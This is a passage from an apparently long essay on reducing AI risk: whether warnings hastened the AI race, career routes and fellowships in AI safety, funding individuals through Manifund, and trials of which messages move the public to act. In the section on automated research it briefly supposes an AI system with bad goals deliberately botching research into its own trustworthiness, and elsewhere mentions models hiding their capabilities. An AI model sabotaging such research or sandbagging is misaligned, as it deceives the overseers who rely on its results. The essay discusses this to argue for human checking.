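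Governments may listen to people who run AI companies when they would ignore a volunteer. They may be sincere in their warnings even if they don't slow down, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to someone else. Anthropic, for example, had a chatbot that it had not yet released when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Better evidence could settle some of this. Internal plans from Google, Microsoft and Facebook would show whether they were already aiming at general AI before 2015, or changed course only after DeepMind and OpenAI had shown what was possible. The founders' writings from before they met anyone from the Singularity Institute would show which of them were going to build AI anyway. To find out whether worried founders make a company safer, a researcher could compare their companies with those whose founders dismissed the danger, looking at what share of the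 budget each company spends on safety and how long it holds back finished models.

Until someone does that work, the most likely reading is that the warnings brought the race forward, perhaps by a few years, rather than caused it. They probably also determined who would lead it. OpenAI is the strongest case, because its founders wrote at the time that they were afraid of who would build AI first.

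### Who hears the warning

The effect of a warning depends on what the listener can do about it. Musk funded a laboratory, while a machine-learning student who hears the same argument can choose what to work on, and a legislator can propose a law. Most people can do none of these things, so a conversation with a neighbour is very unlikely to start an AI company. It is also far less likely to do good than Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel was to do harm.

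Someone can believe a warning about AI and still not act on it well. Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Someone who talks to an engineer or an investor should therefore think about what that person is likely to do if convinced, and have something better than building AI to suggest. Altman's whole plan in 2015 followed from the claim that nobody could stop AI, so that was the claim most worth disputing with him.

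The danger that a warning about AI will inspire someone to build it is also much smaller than it was. In 2010 an investor could learn from the Singularity Summit that AGI might be possible and worth a fortune. Investors now hear this from AI companies, so a member of the public who talks about AI risk tells them nothing new about how powerful AI could be. The objection from 2012 is strongest today when the listeners have talent or money and haven't yet decided what to do with it.

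## Changing career to work on AI safety

People who have the talent to build AI but take the warnings about it seriously are usually advised to work in AI safety instead. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people into the field, described the standard route to a junior research job. It starts with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact and a technical course called ARENA, followed by mentored research at SPAR and then MATS.

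### The route into research

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, which most people can try without giving up a job. It began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, and its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants. According to BlueDot's *About us* page, more than 10,000 people have now taken a course.

ARENA is much harder to get into. It received 571 applications for its course in London in May and June 2026, and accepted 5% to 6% of them. Participants spent up to five weeks learning to build and analyse language models, train AI through rewards, and write tests for dangerous abilities. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were working on one. People can also study the material alone. Participants guessed that this would have taken them nearly ten weeks, and one thought the main benefit of the course was the structure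 and motivation to do it at all.

People who prefer policy can take a policy course at this stage instead. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, relaunched a course on US policy in 2025 and also hosts visitors for a year at a time. It lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went that year.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people with experienced mentors for three-month projects. It is part-time and remote, so people can find out whether they like research before leaving their job. Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for a recent round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Applying for several projects helps. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33%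 of those who applied to six or more, though the second group may also have been stronger applicants. The most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, so applicants can improve their chances by looking beyond the famous mentors.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship whose mentors come from AI companies and independent research groups. For the round starting in January 2027, it offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of MATS data, covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. An AI screen removed about a tenth of them, and AI scoring of their materials removed 60% of the rest. Mentors then considered 804 people, and 126 got offers, or 5.7% of all applicants. In summer 2022, MATS accepted a third of its applicants.

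AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months and doesn't require a doctorate or experience in machine learning. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, about $65,000 in all, and roughly $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers, which will run from September 2026 to February 2027.

In 2026, the time from application deadline to last day was about three and a half months for ARENA, four for SPAR and six for MATS's autumn round. Someone who takes all three would need more than 13 months, even if they are never rejected and never have to wait for the next round. People can skip steps, but they should also expect rejections. MATS encourages reapplying and has often accepted people after many attempts.

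### What the employment figures show

The programmes report encouraging results. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, though that phrase could cover a wide range of jobs. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and has hired over 35% of those in past cohorts. Kairos searched for its alumni and found about 80 working full-time at organisations it considers central to AI safety.

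None of these figures is compared with outcomes for similar people who didn't take part. A programme that admits one applicant in 18 selects people who had a good chance of finding such work anyway. For example, when ARENA's summer course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs to go to, but all six had secured them before the course began. The course's clearest effect on employment was that two other participants were being considered for jobs they had learned of through it.

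BlueDot tried to estimate how many people its 2022 course had brought into AI safety. It found that 123 graduates, 37% of the class, were working more or less full-time on AI safety, and that 18 of them had been doing so before the course. Using a 2024 survey and the career plans people had given in 2022, BlueDot judged that 20 of the other 105 would not have been in the field without the course. By that estimate, the course brought in about 6% of its participants, which is a good result for a free course, and it may have helped others enter the field sooner.

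In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. MATS could learn more from comparing the later careers of people just above and just below the cutoff than from any survey of alumni.

In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 named research or technical skills as a way the fellowship had helped them, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to respond. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV does much less for safety because it mainly helps one person get a job ahead of another.

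### Room in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong, estimated that 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy and advocacy. The combined total in 2022 was 400. The estimate relied on websites, LinkedIn profiles and some guesswork. Several readers thought it was too low, and one suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. Kairos and Constellation write of "a few thousand researchers".

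The number of people trying to enter the field is large by comparison. Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If the field kept growing at the rates in the LessWrong post, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else, it would add fewer than 300 jobs in a year, or fewer than 600 if the field is twice as big as the post estimates. Some people attend more than one fellowship, and new money may create jobs faster than before. But unless growth has sped up a great deal, many fellows won't find a job in AI safety.

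Employers still complain that they can't fill posts, mainly because they want experienced people. In late 2025 MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the field has too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Organisations therefore hire only juniors who need little supervision. Employers gave a similar account in BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They most wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which covers public vacancies at eight organisations, classes only 6% of them as open to people early in their careers. The sample is small and excludes unadvertised jobs.

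Kairos and Constellation argue that the worst shortage is of generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders of new organisations. They report that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy often attracts hundreds of applications but no more than five suitable people. Both had a reason to say this, since they were advertising a new training programme for generalists. But Kairos also runs SPAR, the largest research training programme in the field, so it had little reason to play down the need for researchers.

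### What the person hired adds

Suppose an organisation hires a researcher, and the next-best applicant would have done 90% as well. The difference the researcher makes by taking the job is then 10% of the value of their work, or about five weeks' work a year.

That assumes that the next-best applicant, having lost the job, leaves AI safety. If they do other safety work instead, the person hired has added more:

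| What would have happened | What the person hired adds |
|---|---|
| The next-best applicant takes this job if it is free, and otherwise leaves the field | 10 |
| The next-best applicant, losing this job, takes a similar one from someone who would have produced 80 and who then leaves the field | 20 |
| The next-best applicant, losing this job, fills a similar one that would have stayed empty | 100 |
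| Nobody else is suitable, so this job would have stayed empty | 100 |

A person who accepts a job can't know which row applies, but can guess. If there is a one in three chance that the job would have stayed empty, and the first row applies otherwise, the person adds 40 on average. Whatever they would have done for AI safety in their old career must be subtracted from that total. For example, an engineer who would otherwise have stayed in a well-paid job and donated enough to fund a tenth of a researcher adds nothing if the first row applies.

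For someone who only just gets into a large programme, the next-best applicant might do much better than 90%. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive rounds. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not who did well. These results understate how useful applications are for sorting the whole pool, because MATS has ratings only for people it accepted. But they suggest that the last person accepted and the first person refused are hard to tell apart. SPAR tells its applicants something similar.

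The gap between the person hired and the next-best applicant may be wider among the most capable people. Kairos assumes that a few people achieve far more than the rest. If the next-best applicant would do only half as well, the person hired adds 50 even in the first row. Few newcomers can be confident that they are that much better than the next-best applicant.

### Jobs outside research

The last row of the table is the best argument for non-research jobs. If a vacancy really attracts at most five suitable applicants, and sometimes none, there is a fair chance that it would have stayed empty without the person who took it. That chance depends on the type of work.

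Organisations can usually hire accountants, lawyers and personnel managers who know nothing about AI safety, because concern about AI does little to improve their work. Programme managers, recruiters and people who organise fellowships are harder to replace, because they have to judge which projects and people are promising. Kairos and Constellation also count communications staff, who explain research and policy to outsiders, among the hardest people to find.

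Security specialists can protect AI models from theft and help to prevent loss of control by keeping AI agents inside the systems where they are supposed to work. In one analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board, nearly half of the vacancies at the leading AI companies called for information security skills. Few training programmes cover the subject, though MATS now has a track for it and some of Anthropic's fellows work on it.

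Experienced people should have an advantage in generalist AI safety jobs. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that several participants think a capable senior professional can learn enough about AI safety for most of these jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to acquire. Yet in a follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

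Organisations find generalists largely through personal contacts, which may be part of the trouble, since an outsider can know enough to do a job and still never hear of it. Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency to address this. It gives 15 to 30 people three months to run a project among people who might hire them. MATS has started a track for people who want to found organisations or bring others into the field. Someone who can't get into either programme can still build a record by finishing volunteer tasks, as some of the Singularity Institute's early staff did. Generalist work needn't be poorly paid, as Kairos recently advertised jobs at $105,000 to $145,000 a year, and more in expensive cities.

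### Research or advocacy

Some people in the field think too many newcomers go into research of any kind. In 2025, the head of a US advocacy group used websites and LinkedIn to count the people working on AI governance in the United States, excluding technical alignment research. He found the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate.

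He argued that this is the wrong way round, because governance research helps only if someone presents it to decision-makers. He compared the situation to building houses, where a crew of 1,000 can make good use of a full-time surveyor, but if there are only two builders, both should be putting up walls.

His own group was running out of money after most of the field's large donors had turned it down, so he had a stake in the conclusion. He also sorted people by job title, which missed that some researchers also brief politicians. He tried to correct for that with what he thought were generous assumptions, and still found a ratio of almost three to one. A bigger weakness is that a ratio of staff doesn't show what one more person would add. Any number of advocates can use the same good proposal, and more advocates are of little use if they don't know what to ask for. But Kairos and Constellation,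 which train researchers, also think there are now more good ideas ready for use than political will to adopt them.

PauseAI advises people who are just starting in alignment to consider switching to advocacy for a pause, unless they are extremely skilled or have had an important new insight. It argues that without a pause, they won't have time to build a career in alignment that produces anything useful.

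Kairos used to have a similar worry. It once estimated that the best people in its programmes would take one to three years to start making a difference. It now estimates five to nine months, because people have become more willing to leave a degree or a good job to work on the problem. Kairos and Constellation also say that motivated junior people learn quickly enough to be worth training even if there are fewer than three years left.

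Kairos and PauseAI are mostly talking about different people. Kairos's estimate covers only those it considers most promising, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR's participants, and only a small share of applicants get into SPAR. PauseAI makes an exception for much the same group. Everyone else often has to choose between advocacy and another year of applications. Both organisations also have an interest in the answer, since PauseAI needs volunteers and Kairos has just raised $50 million to expand its programmes.

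Career advisers at 80,000 Hours treat personal fit as a separate factor, and for many people it may determine which path they choose. Someone who enjoys working alone on hard technical problems, for example, may be a poor advocate. People also don't have to choose immediately. They can write to a legislator this week and apply to SPAR next month without leaving their job. The main decision is whether to give up a salary or several years, and it depends heavily on how soon they think AI will become dangerous.

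### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work that these courses train people for. For example, some of Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that found two previously unknown security flaws. Newcomers seem to expect to work with such agents. Lessons on coding with them were among the additions participants in ARENA's summer course requested most.

If AI takes over more of this work, slow routes into research become less attractive. A doctorate begun now will take several years, and much of the work it prepares someone for may be automated before they finish. Hiring managers and others told MATS in interviews that automation was already raising the standard people had to meet. Junior researchers used to be useful for running experiments that senior researchers had designed. AI agents can now run many of these, which leaves beginners fewer tasks to learn from.

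Automation may let someone who directs a group of AI agents well do far more safety research than they could alone. People will still have to check the results, particularly when an AI system is researching whether systems like it can be trusted. A system with bad goals may have reason to get that research wrong, and a person who can't follow the work won't notice. A newcomer is probably better off learning to check such work than learning only to write the code.

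Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. That favours jobs that depend on being a trusted person, such as managing staff or dealing with officials.

### Safety work inside AI companies

Many safety jobs are at the companies building the most powerful AI, and some people object that this work helps those companies build it. One technical example is training a model using people's judgements of its answers, which ARENA teaches and calls the dominant alignment method in use today. The same method made chatbots much more useful, and so helped to sell them.

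People can also move from safety into other work. ARENA tries to select applicants who will go into AI safety, since the skills it teaches are just as useful for general AI development. MATS found three people who had attended before the winter of 2023–24 and said they were now working on AI capabilities, meaning what AI can do. Two of them were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities, though one combined this with alignment work. Three is a small number, but the true figure may be higher because MATS relied on what alumni chose to report.

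Safety staff may also make a company look more careful than it is. OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The timing doesn't show why OpenAI set up the fellowship, but someone considering it could reasonably ask what happened to those teams' work.

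The main reply is that the companies have the most powerful models, and somebody has to study them before the public uses them. Outsiders can do some of this, but insiders see more and can get a company to fix what they find. Much of the work also benefits people outside the companies. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published research, and some fellows released a tool that lets anyone trace part of how a language model reaches its answers.

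A second reply is that if safety-minded people refuse such jobs, the company will hire others who care less. This is replaceability again, and it applies to the good a person does as well as the harm. If the next-best applicant would do 90% as well and would otherwise leave the field, someone who takes a safety job adds only a tenth of what the job does for safety and a tenth of whatever it does to speed up AI. The argument also fails if everyone relies on it, as it does for investors in AI companies, because a company would find it harder to hire if no worried researcher would join.

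Whether a job is worth taking depends mostly on the work. An applicant can consider whether an AI company would pay for that work even if nobody there feared losing control of AI. The company has strong commercial reasons to make its model follow instructions more reliably, so it will find someone to do that anyway, and the result makes the product more powerful. It has less reason to pay people to look for signs that a model is hiding what it can do. An applicant who can't find out which kind of work they would do can look for a job at an independent evaluator such as METR, or at a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute.

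## Funding people directly instead of organisations

A person who doesn't want to change career can still pay for somebody else to work on AI safety. They can pay a particular researcher, fund a single project or help a friend through a career change, instead of giving to a charity and letting its staff choose the work.

### A price list from 2012

In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote a series of posts called "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction" to show donors what their money would buy. The posts described projects the Singularity Institute could carry out, with costs where he had them. One was an online encyclopedia of AI risk, because most of the research existed only in the heads and private documents of a few people. In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, Muehlhauser (2012) estimated that it would take two years and cost $462,000, almost as much as the whole institute spent in a year. This included $48,000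 for staff time, $384,000 for outside researchers and writers, and $30,000 for the website.

One reader warned that most wikis end up abandoned, and another couldn't judge the project without knowing what else the money could buy. Wei Dai, a regular on LessWrong, suggested improving that site's existing wiki instead. By November the institute had done so, getting part of what it wanted without first raising $462,000. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) reports these changes, thanks 11 people for the work and calls it preparation for the larger wiki.

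*Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012) described a cheaper proposal, a summer programme on rationality called SPARC for teenagers who are exceptionally good at mathematics, and put its cost at roughly $30,000. SPARC first ran that August and has run every year since. It now costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year for about 30 students, and in 2026 it was asking the public to fund students' own projects. It is unclear how much SPARC has done about AI risk. The first programme had no classes on existential risk, though SPARC now teaches AI safety. Its appeal mentions alumni who founded valuable companies and published notable research, but not how many went to work on AI risk.

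In 2012 a supporter who liked one of these projects had to give the money to the institute and hope that it went ahead.

### Ways to pay people directly

Manifund, a website that Austin Chen founded in 2023, lets anyone post a project and anyone else fund it. If a project doesn't reach its minimum funding goal, donors get their money back. Manifund allows grants to individuals as well as charities, but not political donations. It publishes every grant it makes.

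Donors who don't feel able to choose a project can give to a regrantor, someone Manifund trusts to spend other people's money. They can pick an existing regrantor or suggest a new one, and Manifund asks them to add 5% for its running costs (*Regranting in 2026*, 2026). According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Some grants are much smaller, such as $502 to help a researcher travel from China to a conference and $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo.

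A prize pays for work that is already finished, so the donor doesn't have to predict who will succeed. By September 2026, for example, the Corrigibility Research Fund had paid $75,000 for existing research on AI that accepts correction. But people can only compete for a prize if they can afford to work unpaid.

Someone can pay a friend's costs directly, without a website, and the sum can be modest. Joel Becker, a regrantor, heard the philosopher Robert Long describe research he wanted to do on whether AI could be conscious. Long needed little help but hesitated to ask AI companies for it. In October 2023, Becker gave him $7,200 so that he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long finished a paper and went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. His subject is the welfare of AI systems, so the grant did little to prevent loss of control of AI,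 but a donor could do the same for a friend who works on that.

The friend should first try to get the money elsewhere. Some fellowships pay a stipend, and BlueDot Impact now makes grants as well as running courses. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that BlueDot gives up to $20,000 for small projects, with an application that takes about 15 minutes, and up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Decisions take an average of five days for the small grants and 12 for the career grants. A donor's money is most useful before the friend commits to full-time work, for example to cover a month off their job to find out whether the career suits them.

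### One grant from proposal to result

In 2023 four researchers asked for funding on Manifund to spend six months on "developmental interpretability". Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. The four suspected that a model's internal structure forms in sudden steps during training. To find out whether the approach was worth pursuing, they planned to look for these steps in several models and compare them with structures already known to exist in the finished versions.

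They also had to explain how the project could do harm and what other funding they had. They answered that the project might help people build more capable AI, though they thought this unlikely in the first year. They had applied to two other funders but had no money yet.

That August four regrantors gave them $143,200. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the team's Jesse Hoogland at MATS, so he knew more about Hoogland than a funder could learn from any proposal. Two of the others contributed because Hubinger had backed the project, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. In October the team launched a research group called Timaeus, which received $455,000 later that autumn from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, gave Timaeus $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced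 that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation to which Coefficient has given $160 million.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what the 2023 donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant and divides by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

(0.2 × $160,000,000) ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

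On that basis, the regrantors' $143,200 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting. The result depends heavily on the assumption that Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit. If it deserves 5%, the money has grown 13-fold, and if it deserves half, as the make-up of the founding team might suggest, 133-fold.

A bigger problem is that this calculation measures how much money later funders gave, not how much safer AI became. The $160 million is a cost, and nobody yet knows how much it will improve safety. The calculation also ignores what would have happened anyway. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025), a review for Manifund, concludes that Timaeus would probably have got its other early funding without the regrantors. Hoogland says their support let the team start months earlier, and he is fairly sure it helped persuade SFF and others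 to fund Timaeus.

This grant gave the research a few months' head start before a much larger funder expanded it, which is a good result for $143,200. But Manifund picked the grant afterwards as perhaps the best of 201 projects, so it is a poor guide to what the average grant achieves.

### What a small donor may know

Hubinger's advantage was that he had worked with the applicant. Many people outside the field know a colleague, a former student or a member of a local group equally well. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi (2025) advises donors to give where they have this kind of knowledge, and to favour projects that large funders would find hard to understand.

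Large funders can't look at everything. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that staff time is the main limit on the organisation's work and that it will keep turning down some good proposals. The organisation usually finds projects through its own research rather than applications, so it may never hear of someone with no contacts in the field. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000.

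A funding round in July 2026 suggests that worthwhile small projects go without money. Grantmaking.ai, a new project at Manifund, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. An endorsement doesn't prove that a project is good, but those projects are a reasonable place for a donor to start.

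*Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* offers rules of thumb that apply equally to private donors. It favours grants that are too small or too politically awkward for other funders, and people who don't realise they should ask for funding. It advises against getting excited about obvious cases, such as helping an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist change career, because somebody else will pay.

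Small donors have lost some of their advantage in speed. A first grant in 2023 saved Timaeus months, but BlueDot now decides on small grants within days, and Coefficient recently approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

### Why large funders may have been right to refuse

Suppose 100 projects apply to a large funder and 30 of them are good. The funder is careful but not perfect, and accepts 24 of the good ones and seven of the 70 poor ones. Of the 69 it turns down, only six are good. A donor who picks one of these at random has a 9% chance of backing a good project, compared with 30% before the funder chose. (The numbers are invented.)

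The chance is still 30% for similar projects that never applied. A donor should therefore ask whether anyone has already turned the project down, and why. Neel Nanda, a regrantor who works at Google DeepMind, gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship partly because he thought other funders had overlooked it rather than rejected it. Funders may also refuse a project for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as a policy against supporting political work or too few staff to supervise another grant. AISafety.info's appeal for money raised almost nothing, and a donor would want to know whether funders overlooked it, thought it was weak, or declined for some other reason.

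Small donors also repeat each other's work. If 20 people each give $250 to a $5,000 project and spend two hours checking it, they use 40 hours on a check that one regrantor could have done in two. If each assumes the others have checked, perhaps nobody has. Even regrantors don't always judge independently, since two of the four named on the Timaeus grant were following Hubinger.

A donor has little control over what an individual does once the grant is paid. Long thought his grant had been extremely useful, but he apologised on Manifund for a "ridiculously slow update". Even a large funder can miss something important about a person. SFF announced its 2026 grants on 30 September and three days later withdrew one, to a man it had funded before, because it found public statements he had made objectionable. Few people like to ask a friend for a progress report, so it helps to agree beforehand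 on one piece of work that the friend will finish and show to someone who can judge it.

Giving through Manifund solves only some of this. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* praises several of its regrantors, but says that many of the best seem inactive and that others were bad choices, including one who had left a research group to start an AI capabilities company. *A qualitative case for LTFF* points out that nobody with a budget has to look at a given proposal, and that applicants can't explain private circumstances on a public page. It argued for a rival fund, which has since closed, but both of its criticisms follow from how the site works.

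### The money available in 2026

These are the seven largest of the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
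| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| All 13 funders | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 by its own narrower count, which covers technical safety, security and training people for the field. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a less certain source of funding. By November it had not published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI, and AI safety researchers had no way to apply.

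Staff at AI companies may soon give far more. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give almost $40 billion across all causes. A twentieth of that $40 billion would be enough to double what AI safety receives. Coefficient's head, Alexander Berger, told Smith that he has "basically no idea" what will happen, because the Anthropic donors will each decide for themselves. Manifund is already inviting AI company staff to become regrantors with their own money.

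### One more gift or one more hour

If every doubling of the field's funding does the same amount of good, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the growth in total funding, and $1,000 given in 2026 achieves about as much as $300 did in 2025. The real fall is probably smaller, because there are also more people and projects to support. A gift to someone no large funder would have found may do as much good as before.

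People who intend to give have reason to do it soon. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new organisations take time to build, and that money arriving in 2028 or 2029 may come too late to be useful. A small gift will also matter less once the expected wave of donations from AI company staff arrives.

According to Coefficient, there are now "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". That makes work more valuable relative to money, but only if money can't easily buy it. An hour of unpaid translation saves an organisation only what a translator would charge, and that sum matters less to it than it did. An experienced manager who moves into AI safety, or a researcher who supervises a beginner, offers something that funders are struggling to find at any price. For most people, the equivalent is something that depends on who they are, such as speaking to their own legislator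 as a voter.

Someone who knows a promising person can also spend an hour helping them get money from a large funder. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026 with €50 million, accepts nominations. Helping a friend apply to BlueDot for $10,000 takes an evening, and if it raises the chance of a grant by ten percentage points, it is worth $1,000 to the friend on average. The gain for AI safety is smaller, because BlueDot would otherwise have given the money to somebody else. It could still be worth more than the helper could afford to donate, provided the friend is a better candidate than the applicant who misses out.

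## Which messages lead people to act

Talking to friends, neighbours and readers about AI risk needs no grant or new career, and guides for the public recommend it more than any other action. Wiblin notes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. So a conversation achieves little unless it makes the listener more likely to do something, such as write to a legislator. Researchers have begun to test which messages have that effect.

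### The Social Change Lab trial

The most direct test is a trial that Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published in March 2026 as *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

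People don't always do what they say they will, so a good trial also has to observe their actions. Social Change Lab proposed to record both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition, in its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The researchers scored each harm on an index of how strongly it moved people to act. Environmental harms scored highest at 100, job loss scored 58, and damage to relationships scored 38. Human extinction scored lowest at 14.

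The index compares the harms with one another, so 100 only marks the best of those tested. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted, and it needn't mean that extinction had a seventh of the effect of environmental harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 25% after reading about extinction and 30% after reading about environmental harms. The extinction text would then have half the effect of the environmental one (5 percentage points against 10), but it would score 14 on a scale that ran from 0 for 24.2% to 100 for 30%.

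Chance also affects the ranking. With the eight groups proposed, each would have about 430 people. If a quarter of them sign, two equally persuasive texts will differ by at least three percentage points nearly a third of the time, so harms with similar scores could easily swap places in a second trial.

People don't always act on the issue that alarms them most. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harms were the most likely to lead people to act.

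Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening, and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. Extinction would kill everyone's children, so a speaker can appeal to that sense of responsibility while still talking about extinction. Making extinction feel present is harder, and bringing a forecast forward by some years apparently isn't enough. ScienceBlog describes a survey in which Menon and Zhang told people that advances in AI would arrive sooner, and found that this created no urgency.

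The finding about anger needs some caution, because people already inclined to act may also get angry more easily. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* covers research in which outrage made people share petitions more, and sharing predicted more signatures. But among petitions shared equally often, those expressing more outrage tended to get fewer signatures, and overall, outrage wasn't associated with more signatures. Making a friend angry may therefore do little to get them to sign a petition.

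### Why extinction may move so few people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) proposes three psychological barriers. People avoid reminders of their own death and may reject a message that contains one. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI improving itself faster and faster feel unrealistic. They also engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. People have seen takeovers in films, but films make the danger look like fiction.

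Trippenbach and colleagues took these barriers from research on other subjects and didn't test them separately on AI. The barrier about death fits their own evidence poorly. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite prominent public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories also remind people of death. They seem to have had more effect because any parent can imagine losing a child, which supports the barrier about personal experience instead.

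The same is true of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved the public. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, it did so because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

In October 2025 they also ran their own test of 18 messages on six themes. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

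This method separates messages well but shows only how they compare. A message that most people find persuasive can still come last if they like the others more. Nobody in the survey had to act, which may explain why jobs led in the American test but scored only 58 in the British trial. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The American test had no environmental theme, so it can't confirm the British winner, but its result on extinction matches the British one.

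### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which stayed much higher. They were testing the argument, made by some critics of AI safety, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. According to the University of Zurich, where Gilardi is a professor, other participants read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

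Hoes and Gilardi's findings suggest that mentioning extinction is unlikely to make a friend care less about biased hiring software. But they measured worry after a short exposure, and extinction could still compete with other AI issues for a legislature's limited time. *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study, also found that about three minutes of reading about catastrophic risk raised concern and support for regulation. Messages about extinction can evidently change what people think, but it is unclear whether they lead people to act.

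### Concrete harms or plain speech

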